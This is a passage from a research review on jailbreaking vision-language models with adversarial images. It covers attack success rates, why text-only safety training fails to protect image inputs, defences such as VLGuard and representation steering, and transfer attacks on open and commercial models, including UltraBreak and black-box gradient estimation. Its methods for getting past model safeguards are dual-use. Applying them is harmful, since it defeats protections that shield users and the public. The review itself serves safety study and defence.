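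The main result is the 79.9%, measured on held-out requests with ε = 16/255. An ordinary image scored 51.5%, and an image optimised for the 66 sentences scored 63.4% even with no limit on the changes. GPT-4 judged the model's actual replies, which matters because an attack on a predictor could change the predictor's output without changing the model's reply. The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because its training requests came from the same three datasets as the test requests, while the older image was again optimised without any requests.

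### Which target works best?

All three newer targets outperformed the 66 sentences, and all three used additional material in the form of requests, answers or extra target words. None of the studies tested an image optimised only for "Sure, here is". *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* did use an agreeing target, but its gain on Qwen2-VL came from scoring that target differently, not from choosing it over another kind.

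Figures from different papers can't be compared directly because they may measure different things. At ε = 32/255, Bailey and colleagues reported 90% compliance with harmful requests on LLaVA with a LLaMA-2-13B-Chat backbone, while Qi and colleagues reported 52.3% toxic continuations on a close relative of that model. A calm, detailed answer to a dangerous question would raise the compliance rate but not the toxicity rate, and a stream of insults might do the reverse.

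Using the same requests doesn't make results comparable either. Liu and Tang tested the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 on Qi and colleagues' 40 requests and, like them, judged the attacked replies by hand. They report 10% success without an attack and 60% with one, while Qi and colleagues' results come to about 40% and 82%. Liu and Tang's attack produced a larger gain despite its lower final rate. The success rates without an attack differ by about 30 points, which is more than either Liu and Tang or Xu and colleagues gained by changing the target.

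The choice of automated judge matters here too. Kim and colleagues used three judges to score InstructBLIP's replies to AdvBench requests with an ordinary image, and the resulting rates ranged from 1.2% to 62.1%.

The experiments show that an image can weaken refusals without an agreeing opening as its target, but not whether such an opening is the best target. The different targets may also have more in common than their losses suggest. Xu and colleagues decoded MiniGPT-4's internal state into words, layer by layer, for examples that failed before the attack and succeeded after it. Words such as "sorry" ranked high before the attack and words such as "steps" ranked high afterwards, although the loss had not specified any words. In those examples, optimising only for success had produced something close to an agreeing opening.

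## Does text-only safety training protect the image input?

LLaMA-2 is a text model, and Meta taught it to refuse with text. It still gave in to the images that Niu's group optimised, and to text that the group derived from those images. There are three plausible reasons why refusals learned from text might fail when a picture is present:

- Coverage: image vectors lie outside the range of inputs on which the backbone learned to refuse.
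- Weakening: adding vision damages the backbone's refusals, so the model complies more often even with ordinary images.
- Search: current safety training fails against any input that an attacker can optimise freely, and text only seems safer because it is harder to search.

These explanations make different predictions, though more than one can be true. If the problem is that safety training didn't cover images, including them should solve it. If adding vision weakens refusals, a vision-language model should refuse less often than its language-model backbone even when no one is attacking it. If the problem is the attacker's ability to search for images that work, optimised images should keep working after safety training on images, while unoptimised images should have no general advantage over text.

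### Refusals lost during visual training

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) tested for weakened safety training by giving the same written requests, without images, to three language models and to the vision-language models built on them. Because no images were used, unfamiliar image vectors can't explain any difference in the responses.

The table gives the share of requests that each backbone answered, then the share that the vision-language model answered. Any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as an answer. XSTest is a benchmark that mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

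| Requests | Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama-2-7B-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.3% → 6.5% | 0.4% → 2.1% | 0% → 19.0% |
| AdvBench, with an instruction to open by agreeing | 69.4% → 78.3% | 49.8% → 74.2% | 7.5% → 22.5% |
| XSTest, harmful | 9.5% → 26.5% | 5.5% → 10.0% | 3.0% → 16.5% |
| XSTest, harmless | 74.0% → 91.2% | 75.2% → 85.2% | 68.4% → 88.8% |

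All three models answered more of everything after visual training. Some of that is welcome, because they also stopped refusing many harmless questions.

Zong and colleagues looked for a cause in LLaVA's training data, where the classifier Llama Guard flagged 247 examples as unsafe. When they retrained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA without those examples, the share of XSTest's harmful questions it answered fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, still far above Vicuna's 9.5%. Either ordinary training examples also make the model refuse less often, or Llama Guard missed many harmful ones.

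The MiniGPT-v2 column also shows that the model answered about a fifth of AdvBench with no image, so some of the 92% success rate that Niu's group reported for it may not be due to the jailbreak image.

But a jailbreak image can work without this kind of damage. Optimised images also changed the behaviour of MiniGPT-4 and of the LLaVA model that Qi and colleagues attacked, and the backbones of both models had stayed frozen during visual training.

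### The effect of an ordinary image

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) kept the requests the same and varied the images. It used VLSafe, which pairs 1,110 harmful requests with harmless images. The model can answer these requests without looking at the image. A Llama 3.1 model judged whether each reply was unsafe.

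| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and original image | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Request and image with added noise | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |
| Request and blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request and written caption of the image | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

A blank image did about as much harm as a real one, so the content of these pictures hardly mattered. A caption, which gave the model much of the same information in words, raised the unsafe rate of the smaller LLaVA by less than four points. The harm came mainly from the input arriving as image vectors, which is good evidence for the coverage explanation.

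The effect was smaller on requests that already contained a handwritten jailbreak. The smaller LLaVA gave unsafe replies to 12.7% of these without an image and 21.5% with one. The effect also depends on the underlying language model. All three models in the table use Vicuna. The LLaMA-2 version of LLaVA that Bailey and colleagues attacked complied with only 4% of requests when given an ordinary photograph. *Text2VLM* (2025) also found that LLaVA and VILA models refused fewer harmful prompts in multimodal form than in text, especially medical ones. On its other datasets, the models often failed to refuse even in text.

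Liu and colleagues then looked inside the models. They recorded the internal state at the last token of the input, which is the state from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. Inputs with images formed a separate cluster from inputs without them. To move the state back, they used the correction

h* = h(image, request) + α [h(request) − h(blank image, request)]

where h is the internal state and α sets the strength. The bracket is an estimate of what any image does to the state, with the sign reversed. In its best version, the correction cut LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate from 61.5% to 3.2%, while its score on a science quiz fell from 68.0 to 66.1.

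If the image is blank and α is 1, the first and last terms cancel, leaving only h(request). The correction then effectively removes the image, so refusals return, as expected. This result confirms that the shift causes the loss of refusals, but doesn't show which part of the shift is responsible.

### Which part of the shift matters

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, tried to isolate that part. They gave three open models requests whose text was openly harmful, each paired with a related picture, a picture of harmful keywords, or both. They recorded the same last-token state as Liu and colleagues, at every layer, and sorted the harmful requests by whether the model had refused or complied.

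Refused requests, successful jailbreaks and ordinary requests occupied three separate regions of representation space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. Wei and colleagues conclude that a jailbroken model still detects that a request is harmful but fails to refuse it. They also note that many of the harmful replies contained safety warnings.

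Neither observation proves recognition. The ordinary requests came from LLaVA's own training data, so they differed from the harmful ones in topic and style as well as harmfulness. The phrases that counted as warnings included "please note that" and "it is essential to", which often appear in text that contains no warning. But the idea has support elsewhere. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work that found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

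The experiments that changed the internal state are stronger evidence. Wei and colleagues took the average state for successful jailbreaks, μ_jail, and the average for refusals, μ_ref, and defined a direction of length 1 between them:

d = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖

They then measured how far the image had moved the state in that direction:

s = [h(image, request) − h(request)] · d

Their defence subtracts the component s · d from the state when that component is large enough relative to the whole shift. They computed d from 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals, and left those requests out of the tests. The table shows attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B for two benchmarks, using images that combined a picture and keywords.

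| Change to the internal state | Hades | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% |
| Half of the component removed | 46.2% | 52.5% |
| All of the component removed | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| Same amount removed in a random direction | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The reverse also worked. When the researchers pushed the state along d for requests the model had refused, up to 80.1% became jailbreaks, compared with at most 1.6% when they pushed it along a random direction. This matters because, as *Compositional Unalignment* notes, other researchers have found directions that predict a model's behaviour without influencing it.

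The component along d is a fairly small part of the shift an image causes. For successful jailbreaks, the cosine of the angle between the whole shift and d was typically above 0.3. At 0.3, the component accounts for only 0.3² = 9% of the shift's squared length. The image therefore has to move the state in a particular direction, not just far from familiar text, because most of that distance is harmless.

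Wei and colleagues retested Liu and colleagues' correction, which subtracts the general effect of an image. It lowered attack success on Hades only to 74.5% and cut the model's score on MM-Vet, a general benchmark, from 32.1 to 15.3. Removing the narrower component lowered the MM-Vet score by half a point. Liu and colleagues had measured a much smaller loss of ability on other tests, so the two groups' implementations or settings may have differed.

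D'Incà and colleagues add evidence that refusals learned from text remain available when the model sees an image. They found a refusal direction using text alone and added it to the models' internal state while the models captioned pictures. The models then refused to caption more of the unsafe pictures, but stronger settings also made them refuse more of the safe ones.

### Did the test include optimised images?

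Wei and colleagues tested optimised images, but their results provide little evidence about whether the defence stops them. One test set contained 750 images that earlier researchers had optimised on LLaVA-1.5-7B to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, each joined to an ordinary harmful picture and keywords. The defence cut the success rate of these combined images from 76.1% to 11.3%. But without the defence, harmful pictures and keywords alone had succeeded 84.9% of the time, so the optimised part added no visible benefit. The drop therefore mainly shows that the defence works against ordinary harmful images.

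They also ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew the direction, the threshold and the rule for removing the component. The attacker optimised a patch covering the top quarter of each image. Against the defence, this patch succeeded at most 14% of the time, hardly more than the 12% for an ordinary patch made without that knowledge. But the ordinary patch succeeded 79% of the time on the undefended model, again no better than the harmful pictures alone. These results don't establish that the attack was strong enough for its failure to be evidence of robustness.

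The measurements on newer models are more informative about weakening. With the same kind of picture and keywords, and no defence, Hades requests succeeded 14.9% of the time on Qwen2-VL, 11.1% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2.4% on Qwen3-VL. Ordinary images therefore don't always weaken a model's safety as much as they weakened LLaVA's. But GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash also refused less often with an image in the MMAligner study, so the problem hasn't disappeared.

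### Text-only training that protected images

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, provide the main evidence against the view that text-only training can't protect the image input. They reasoned that every input eventually passes through the language backbone, so it might be enough to change the backbone. They used unlearning, a kind of training that lowers the probability of unwanted output, with the loss

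L = −0.5 · L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + D(ordinary requests)

The first two terms use the negative log-probability of a reply to a harmful request. The minus sign on the first term makes the harmful answer less likely, and the second term makes a refusal more likely. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the new one on ordinary requests, which discourages other changes. In the text-only version, the training data contained no images.

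For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on images, either by unlearning or by ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. The table shows how often two sets of image-based attacks succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
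| Unlearning, FigStep images | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| Refusals, FigStep images | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 hours |
| Refusals, JailBreakV images | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

Text-only unlearning did best on both sets, and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions about images stayed at about 68%. The results were similar for LLaVA-1.6, which has a different backbone.

This comparison between text and image training data favours text, because the text dataset covered a wider range of harmful content than FigStep, which consists of 500 questions in a single format. Refusal training on the more varied JailBreakV images nearly matched the text-only method. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether it includes images.

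Zong and colleagues had found almost the opposite when they fine-tuned LLaVA on a text-only safety dataset. The model stopped answering AdvBench requests, but it still answered 85.1% of harmful requests about harmless pictures, compared with 87.5% before the fine-tuning. FigStep's success rate fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested FigStep, using human judges, and found that text-only unlearning reduced its success rate from 53.8% to 5.7%.

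The type of training is a likely reason for the difference. Zong and colleagues taught the model to refuse, which may change little beyond the opening words of a reply. Unlearning also lowers the probability of harmful words later on, much like the recovery examples that protected Llama-2 against prefilling. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, the unlearned model begins to answer and then breaks off to refuse. But the two groups also used different text and judges, and their main results don't compare the two kinds of training on the same text.

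Those results also don't include an image optimised against the unlearned model. Jailbreak in Pieces does use optimised images, but it optimises them to make the vision encoder's output resemble its output for harmful content. Attackers had also prepared the images in advance. The unlearned model therefore learned to refuse harmful content delivered through a strange image. A harder test would be an attacker who computes gradients through the model's new weights.

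### Safety training with images

Zong and colleagues' VLGuard dataset pairs about 2,000 images with about 3,000 requests and suitable replies. Some images are harmful in themselves. Others are harmless but come with both a safe and an unsafe request, so the model can't learn to judge by the image alone.

| Test of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before | After text-only safety data | After VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
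| AdvBench, with an instruction to open by agreeing | 78.3% | 8.9% | 13.1% |
| Harmful request, harmless image | 87.5% | 85.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmful image | 72.6% | 56.6% | 0.2% |
| FigStep | 90.4% | 87.0% | 0% |

A model trained on 500 of the images, none of them about privacy, still refused all the harmful test images about privacy. The data also worked when the researchers mixed it into LLaVA's original training, where it made up only 0.3% of the second stage. But when the training didn't also include some ordinary examples, the model became too cautious and answered only 41.6% of XSTest's harmless questions.

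The results so far fit the coverage explanation well, since training on a few thousand examples with images nearly eliminated the weakness to ordinary images. Zong and colleagues then attacked the trained models using Qi and colleagues' method at ε = 16/255. The table gives the share of outputs with at least one toxic trait, as scored by Detoxify.

| Model | Ordinary image | Optimised image |
|---|---|---|
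| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| With VLGuard mixed into its training | 19.3% | 41.5% |
| With VLGuard training added afterwards | 15.2% | 37.9% |

The optimised image raised the original model's toxicity rate by 10 points and each safety-trained model's by about 22. Safety training lowered toxicity by 20 to 24 points with an ordinary image, but by only 8 to 11 points with the optimised one. Under attack, the trained models were about as toxic as the original model was with an ordinary image.

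The search explanation predicts this result, although the test measured toxic language and not help with harmful requests. The coverage explanation could also account for it, because VLGuard contains ordinary pictures and the optimised image may still have been outside the range that the training covered. That broad version of the coverage explanation is hard to refute, because any successful attack can count as a gap in coverage. Adversarial training, which trains the model on optimised images, tests the explanation more directly.

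Later work suggests that refusals can fail to carry over between two tasks that both use images, not only from text to images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model to refuse two kinds of harmful request: questions about an image and requests to locate something in it. Training on questions alone left refusals of harmful location requests near their original level. Training on location requests alone raised refusals of both kinds, but made the model refuse harmless questions more often.

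Some of this later work doesn't consider attackers who have gradients. *DAVSP* (2025) trains a visual safety prompt, an addition to the image input that encourages safe behaviour, and assumes an attacker can only send inputs and read replies. It excludes white-box attacks because they are rarely possible against a model behind an online service. That is reasonable for a company that keeps its weights private, but not for an open model, where anyone can compute the gradients.

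### Images that nobody optimised with gradients

Two studies of black-box attacks on commercial models suggest that image attacks don't work better than text attacks when the attacker can't use gradients. If text-only training left the image input generally exposed, we would expect image attacks to work better even then.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) attacked the same models through text and through images, using 159 harmful requests and checking apparent successes by hand. Image attacks were consistently less successful. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, image attacks on GPT-4o succeeded on 56% of requests and text attacks on 87%. GPT-4o had to read each request from an image processed at its low-detail setting, so some attempts may have failed because it couldn't see the text well enough.

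*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compared four visual attacks with text versions of the same ideas on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It reports success rates for both versions in 23 of the 24 combinations of attack and model. With five attempts per request, the visual version succeeded more often in 11 combinations and the text version in 12.

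| Largest gap in each direction | Visual version | Text version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.8% | 58.8% |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically extend to harmful intent in images. The first row of the table supports this, since the same model resisted the text version much better. But the full results don't show that models are generally more vulnerable to images than to text. For one of the four attacks, the text version succeeded more often on every model for which they report both versions, and the models misunderstood the visual version more often. These visual attacks could become more effective as models get better at interpreting pictures.

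### How far the claim holds

There is good evidence that text-only refusal training protects poorly against images in models of LLaVA's generation. Even a blank image could undo much of what the underlying language model had learned about refusing. Not all text-only training is this weak, since unlearning protected the same models against several kinds of harmful image. These results also don't establish that attacking a model through images is always easier than through text.

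The lack of pictures in safety training is probably not the main reason optimised images work. VLGuard adds pictures to safety training, and the attack still removed more than half of its benefit. Text search also did nearly as well as the best images on the model that Bailey and colleagues attacked, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that optimising images took about as long against backbones with safety training as against those without. The search explanation fits these results best, though the VLGuard result comes from one small model and a measure of toxic language.

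A cleaner test would train copies of one model on matched safety data, with and without images, and then optimise both an image and a text against each copy. Zong and colleagues came close, but they didn't run the optimised-image attack on the copy trained only on text. Their results therefore can't show whether adding images to the training gives extra protection against an attacker who can use the model's gradients.

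## Do jailbreak images work on models they were not made for?

The developers of the leading commercial models keep the weights private, so an attacker has to make an image on an open model or work from the closed model's outputs alone. The risk to closed models therefore depends mostly on whether images made on open models also work on them. An image that also worked for many different harmful requests would be worse, because one skilled person could make it and anyone could reuse it.

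### Three conflicting early results

By early 2024, three groups had tested transfer and reached quite different answers, partly because they had measured different things.

Qi and colleagues optimised images on each of three models to make it produce their derogatory sentences, then tested each image on the other two models. They prompted the models with the phrases from RealToxicityPrompts and counted the share of outputs with at least one toxic trait.

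| Image | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| Made on MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| Made on InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| Made on LLaVA | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

Toxicity rose in every case, but by very different amounts. The image made on MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's toxicity rate by 23 points, almost as much as the 27 points from an image made on InstructBLIP itself. Both models use Vicuna as their backbone. On LLaVA, which used LLaMA-2, images made on the other two models added only 9 to 11 points, compared with 43 for an image made on LLaVA.

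These figures are somewhat generous because, for each pair of models, Qi and colleagues reported the strongest of four images, three with different perturbation limits and one with no limit. The figures also measure toxic language, not compliance with harmful requests.

Bailey and colleagues found no transfer between LLaVA and BLIP-2. Images that made one model write a fixed sentence had a 0% success rate on the other. An image optimised on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together produced the sentence 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2.

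The image still affected BLIP-2, whose loss fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4 during the optimisation. If this is an average per token, the typical probability of a target token rose from about 0.7% to somewhere between 2% and 5%, which is far too low to make a model write a whole sentence exactly. A jailbreak needs only a suitable opening to the reply, so it might have transferred better, but Bailey and colleagues reported transfer rates only for the fixed sentence.

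The most optimistic figures came from Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*. They optimised two images from different random seeds, each on three versions of MiniGPT-4 at once, and tested them on four other models with 100 held-out requests. Their headline success rates, which combine the two images, were 59% on both mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-v2, 33% on InstructBLIP and 28% on LLaVA. When they averaged over the two images instead, the rates were 42%, 30%, 19% and 21%, in the same order.

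The 59% for MiniGPT-v2 combines three types of success. Direct harmful answers account for only 25 points, replies that partly described a harmful picture for 15, and replies that mostly repeated the request for 19. The image may have caused few of even the direct answers, since MiniGPT-v2 answered 19% of AdvBench requests without an image in Zong and colleagues' tests.

Niu and colleagues' rates also lack a baseline, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that LLaVA's rate of about 25% is roughly what they saw on their own models with no attack. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that sampling alone could move a given model's rate by about 10 points in either direction, so the small differences in Niu and colleagues' results are hard to interpret. For example, adding a third surrogate raised the rate for a single image from 24% to 25% on LLaVA and from 49% to 55% on mPLUG-Owl2, which Niu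 and colleagues took as a sign that more surrogates improve transfer.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale, with more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a collection of vision-language models built with the same code but with different encoders, backbones and training data. The group trained 18 more with newer backbones, including Llama 3 and Gemma. This let them test whether an image transfers more easily between models that share a part.

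They summed the usual loss over all requests and all attacked models. They used three sets of requests and replies. The first was AdvBench, whose target replies are openings that agree to the request. The second came from conversations in which people had deliberately provoked a model. The third and largest had 48,000 generated training examples on 51 harmful topics, with complete answers as targets.

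To grade the results, they had Claude 3 Opus rate each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions), then rescaled the rating:

score = (rating − 1) / 4

These scores are average ratings, not success rates. A score of 50% could mean that every reply got a 3, or that half got a 5 and half got a 1. However, a reply that agrees and then says nothing useful should score low, and the researchers compared every optimised image with its starting image. They also tried two automatic classifiers as judges, but dropped them because the classifiers often disagreed with the researchers' own reading of the replies.

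Researchers optimised images on 30 models, one model at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was optimised on in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the backbone had safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model. This held whether or not the two models shared an encoder or a backbone, whether the optimisation started from noise or a photograph, and whichever set of requests the researchers used.

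They then optimised images on eight models at once, using three different groups of eight. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, including on held-out requests, but failed on every model outside it. Optimising for much longer didn't make the images transfer either. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and ended at about the same loss.

This result is striking because attacks on image classifiers often transfer to other models, and so did some optimised text. Text that Zou and colleagues optimised on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, though Schaeffer and colleagues cite later work that questions how universal such text is.

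### Transfer between near-identical models

After finding almost no transfer, Schaeffer and colleagues tested models between which transfer should be easy. They used four models that had started training with the same encoder, Vicuna backbone and random connector weights. The first was trained only on LLaVA's training data, and the other three on the same data plus one or two extra datasets. An image made on the first model raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The first model's own score reached about 87.5%.

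Even this partial transfer faded with training. The group made an image on a model trained for one pass through its data, then tried it on later versions of the same model. It worked best on the versions trained for 1.25 and 1.5 passes. On the version trained for three passes, the score was about 40%, not much above that version's 30% without an attack.

Jailbreak images did not transfer at all between one pair of models with identical starting weights. Developers trained one model's connector and backbone together throughout. For the other model, they trained the connector alone first and then trained both, so it entered joint training with a different connector.

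Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a strong hint that transfer depends on how a model feeds image information into its backbone. In the notation of the LLaVA design, two models A and B with the same encoder g compute

H_A = W_A · g(X)  and  H_B = W_B · g(X)

from the same image X. An attacker who optimises X on model A steers H_A to a place where A's backbone misbehaves. Nothing in the loss controls H_B. If the two connectors differ enough, B's backbone receives quite different vectors, and it makes little difference that the two backbones are alike. The connectors in these experiments were small networks instead of single matrices, but the argument is the same. It would explain why a common encoder or backbone didn't help, although it rests on a single pair of models.

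The idea may also help explain the earlier disagreement. Qi and colleagues saw the largest rise in toxicity for transfer between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. These two models have the same type of encoder and the same backbone, so they may be more similar than most pairs in the larger study. BLIP-2, where Bailey and colleagues got 0%, has the same type of encoder but a backbone from another family.

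In their last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues used nine closely related models. For each target, they optimised an image on one, two or eight of the others as surrogates. Transfer improved as they added surrogates, and with eight the scores came close to the ceiling. The model with the different connector training was again the exception, and even eight surrogates were not enough to jailbreak it. In these tests, adding surrogates helped only when they closely resembled the target.

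An attacker is unlikely to find eight near-copies of a commercial model trained from scratch to optimise an image against. A company that lightly retrains a public model and keeps the result private is more vulnerable, because the original and other people's retrained versions may be similar enough to serve as surrogates. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't say how similar the models must be, because they had no mathematical definition of "highly similar".

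The researchers suggest that images transfer poorly because an attacker has so many to choose from. With roughly 10^2,000,000 possible images of the size they used, the search can find one that exploits a separate quirk in each attacked model rather than a weakness they all share. This fits the finding that eight models took no longer to break than one. If the models had required conflicting changes to the image, the search should have taken longer.

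The group wrote that they "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist", only that they mostly failed to make them despite serious efforts. Limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks, and they thought a different way of optimising might have changed the findings significantly. The failure could have come from the method, as with the early text attacks on Vicuna.

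### UltraBreak: transfer from one surrogate

Later researchers tried to stop the image from depending on quirks of the surrogate. *FORCE* (2025) traces poor transfer to two related problems: jailbreak images rely on features that only the surrogate responds to, and they sit in sharp regions of the loss, where a slight change makes the attack fail. Switching to a model that responds slightly differently to the image can be enough of a change. The method therefore searches for flatter regions, where the attack can survive such differences, and reduces the influence of image details that carry little meaning.

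*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, from February 2026, pursues the same aim with an attack called UltraBreak. The attack rewards the surrogate for agreeing in meaning, even if the wording differs, because a target model may phrase its agreement differently. It also favours patterns that survive when the image moves, rotates or changes size. Pixel-level noise tends not to survive these changes, while coarse shapes do, and the finished images contain marks that look somewhat like letters. Models from different developers all learn to read text and recognise shapes, so such patterns are more likely to affect more than one of them.

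The researchers optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL and tried it on five other open models. The attack also adds written instructions to each request, asking the model to begin its reply with a phrase that signals agreement. Such instructions can sometimes jailbreak a model by themselves, so isolating the image's effect requires a test without the image, which the paper reports for most of the open models. The table shows success rates on AdvBench, as judged by a language model.

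| Model | No attack | Added text only | Added text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (the surrogate) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| Kimi-VL | 4.4% | – | 30.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

LLaVA-1.6 has the highest rate in the table, but the image contributed almost nothing to it. The added text alone came within 1.7 points of that rate, a difference of about one standard error. On SafeBench, another set of harmful requests, the text did slightly better without the image (92.1%) than with it (88.3%).

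The image clearly mattered on the other three targets for which the paper has both figures, adding 62 points on Qwen-VL, 35 on Qwen2.5-VL and 28 on GLM-4.1V, a reasoning model from a different developer. Oddly, on SafeBench, GLM-4.1V complied with 46.0% of requests without an attack but only 7.6% with the added text, so the text seems to have triggered refusals. Adding the image as well raised compliance to 66.0%.

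The text-only test doesn't rule out that any picture would have helped, since Liu and colleagues had shown that even a blank image can weaken refusals. The paper's other tests partly address this, because they pair the same text with images made by weaker versions of the method. On Qwen2.5-VL, an image optimised for agreeing meaning, but without the pressure toward robust patterns, succeeded on only 2.3% of requests, and an image with robust patterns but optimised for exact words succeeded on 2.9%. The full method reached 35.8%, so the presence of a picture can't be the main cause, and neither idea helped much on this model without the other. On Qwen-VL, the weaker images alone reached 27.7% and 51.5%.

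The replies also had some substance. Under attack, Qwen-VL averaged 0.55 out of 1 on Souly and colleagues' score, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 0.27 and GLM-4.1V averaged 0.19. All three scored 0.02 without an attack.

UltraBreak therefore achieved transfer by optimising differently, a possibility Schaeffer and colleagues had left open. Their negative result still describes ordinary optimisation well. The UltraBreak team also tested an older attack, UMK, which optimises an image and a piece of text together. It succeeded on 70.0% of AdvBench requests on the surrogate model but averaged 5.2% on the five other models, slightly below those models' 6.0% average with no attack.

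But an attacker may not need an optimised image. FigStep, which uses pictures of written requests, averaged 66.5% on SafeBench over the five open targets, compared with 71.1% for UltraBreak, and scored higher than UltraBreak on Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V. FigStep needs a new picture for every request, but anyone with basic drawing software can make one.

### Results on commercial models

The researchers tested UltraBreak on three small, inexpensive commercial models. In this test, they left out the most harmful requests, partly to avoid being blocked by the companies, and used a milder opening phrase.

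| Model | No attack | UMK | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 37.8% | 38.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28.0% | 6.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

In the paper, the average success rate on these models is 32.3%, but it was already 20.0% without an attack, so the attack added about 12 points. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 50 requests. With a set that small, the standard error of each gain is between 6 and 9 points, and none of the three gains is convincing by itself. Combined, they are about 2.5 standard errors above zero if the three tests are treated as independent.

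It is also unclear whether the image caused the gain, because the paper includes no test of the added text alone on commercial models. On the open models, the text accounted for anywhere from none of the gain to nearly all of it, so those results don't show how much it contributed on the commercial ones. UMK did almost as well on GPT-4.1-nano despite hardly transferring to the open models, which also raises the possibility that its text was responsible.

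Larger commercial models might be harder to attack this way. In tests within the Qwen family, UltraBreak generally transferred less well to larger targets, up to 32 billion parameters. It transferred better when the images were optimised on a larger surrogate model. The researchers expect that even larger surrogates would make the attack work on larger targets, but they lacked the computing power to check.

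The more recent *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates on much stronger models. Its method starts with two images that each jailbreak a model and searches for a curve of images between them that also work, which gives an attacker many images to choose from. Images optimised on Qwen3-VL succeeded on 41.9% of requests on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep.

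The attacker needs to see how the target behaves first, so this isn't transfer in the strict sense. The method guides its search with two small classifiers trained on the target's replies to earlier jailbreak images. One predicts whether the model will answer at all, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the open model InternVL3.5, removing one classifier cut success from 70.0% to 39.3%, and removing the other cut it to 54.9%. Still, *FORCE*, which has no such classifiers, reached 66.1% on the same model in their comparison, so some newer images transfer well between open models without any feedback from the target.

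The commercial figures are hard to compare with earlier ones, partly because the transfer attack fits each image to a particular request, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that would work for all requests. Zhang and colleagues made a universal image that worked for 34 of 40 unseen requests on Qwen3-VL and 22 of 40 on InternVL3.5.

The benchmark also includes requests for legal, financial and health advice, which the UltraBreak team removed from SafeBench because models can reasonably differ on whether such requests are harmful. The success rate on GPT-5.6 was 59.8% for financial advice and 20.6% for illegal activity. The paper doesn't give success rates for plain requests to the two commercial models, so they may have complied with some of the requests even without the images.

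### Optimising without a surrogate

An attacker could avoid the problem of transfer by optimising the image directly on the closed model. Guan and colleagues did this on three open models while treating their weights as secret. Their method estimates the gradient by a known technique called simultaneous perturbation. In its standard form, the attacker changes every pixel value at once by a small amount c, up or down at random, and then makes the opposite changes. With Δ for the pattern of +1s and −1s, the estimate is

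gradient ≈ Δ · [L(X + cΔ) − L(X − cΔ)] / 2c

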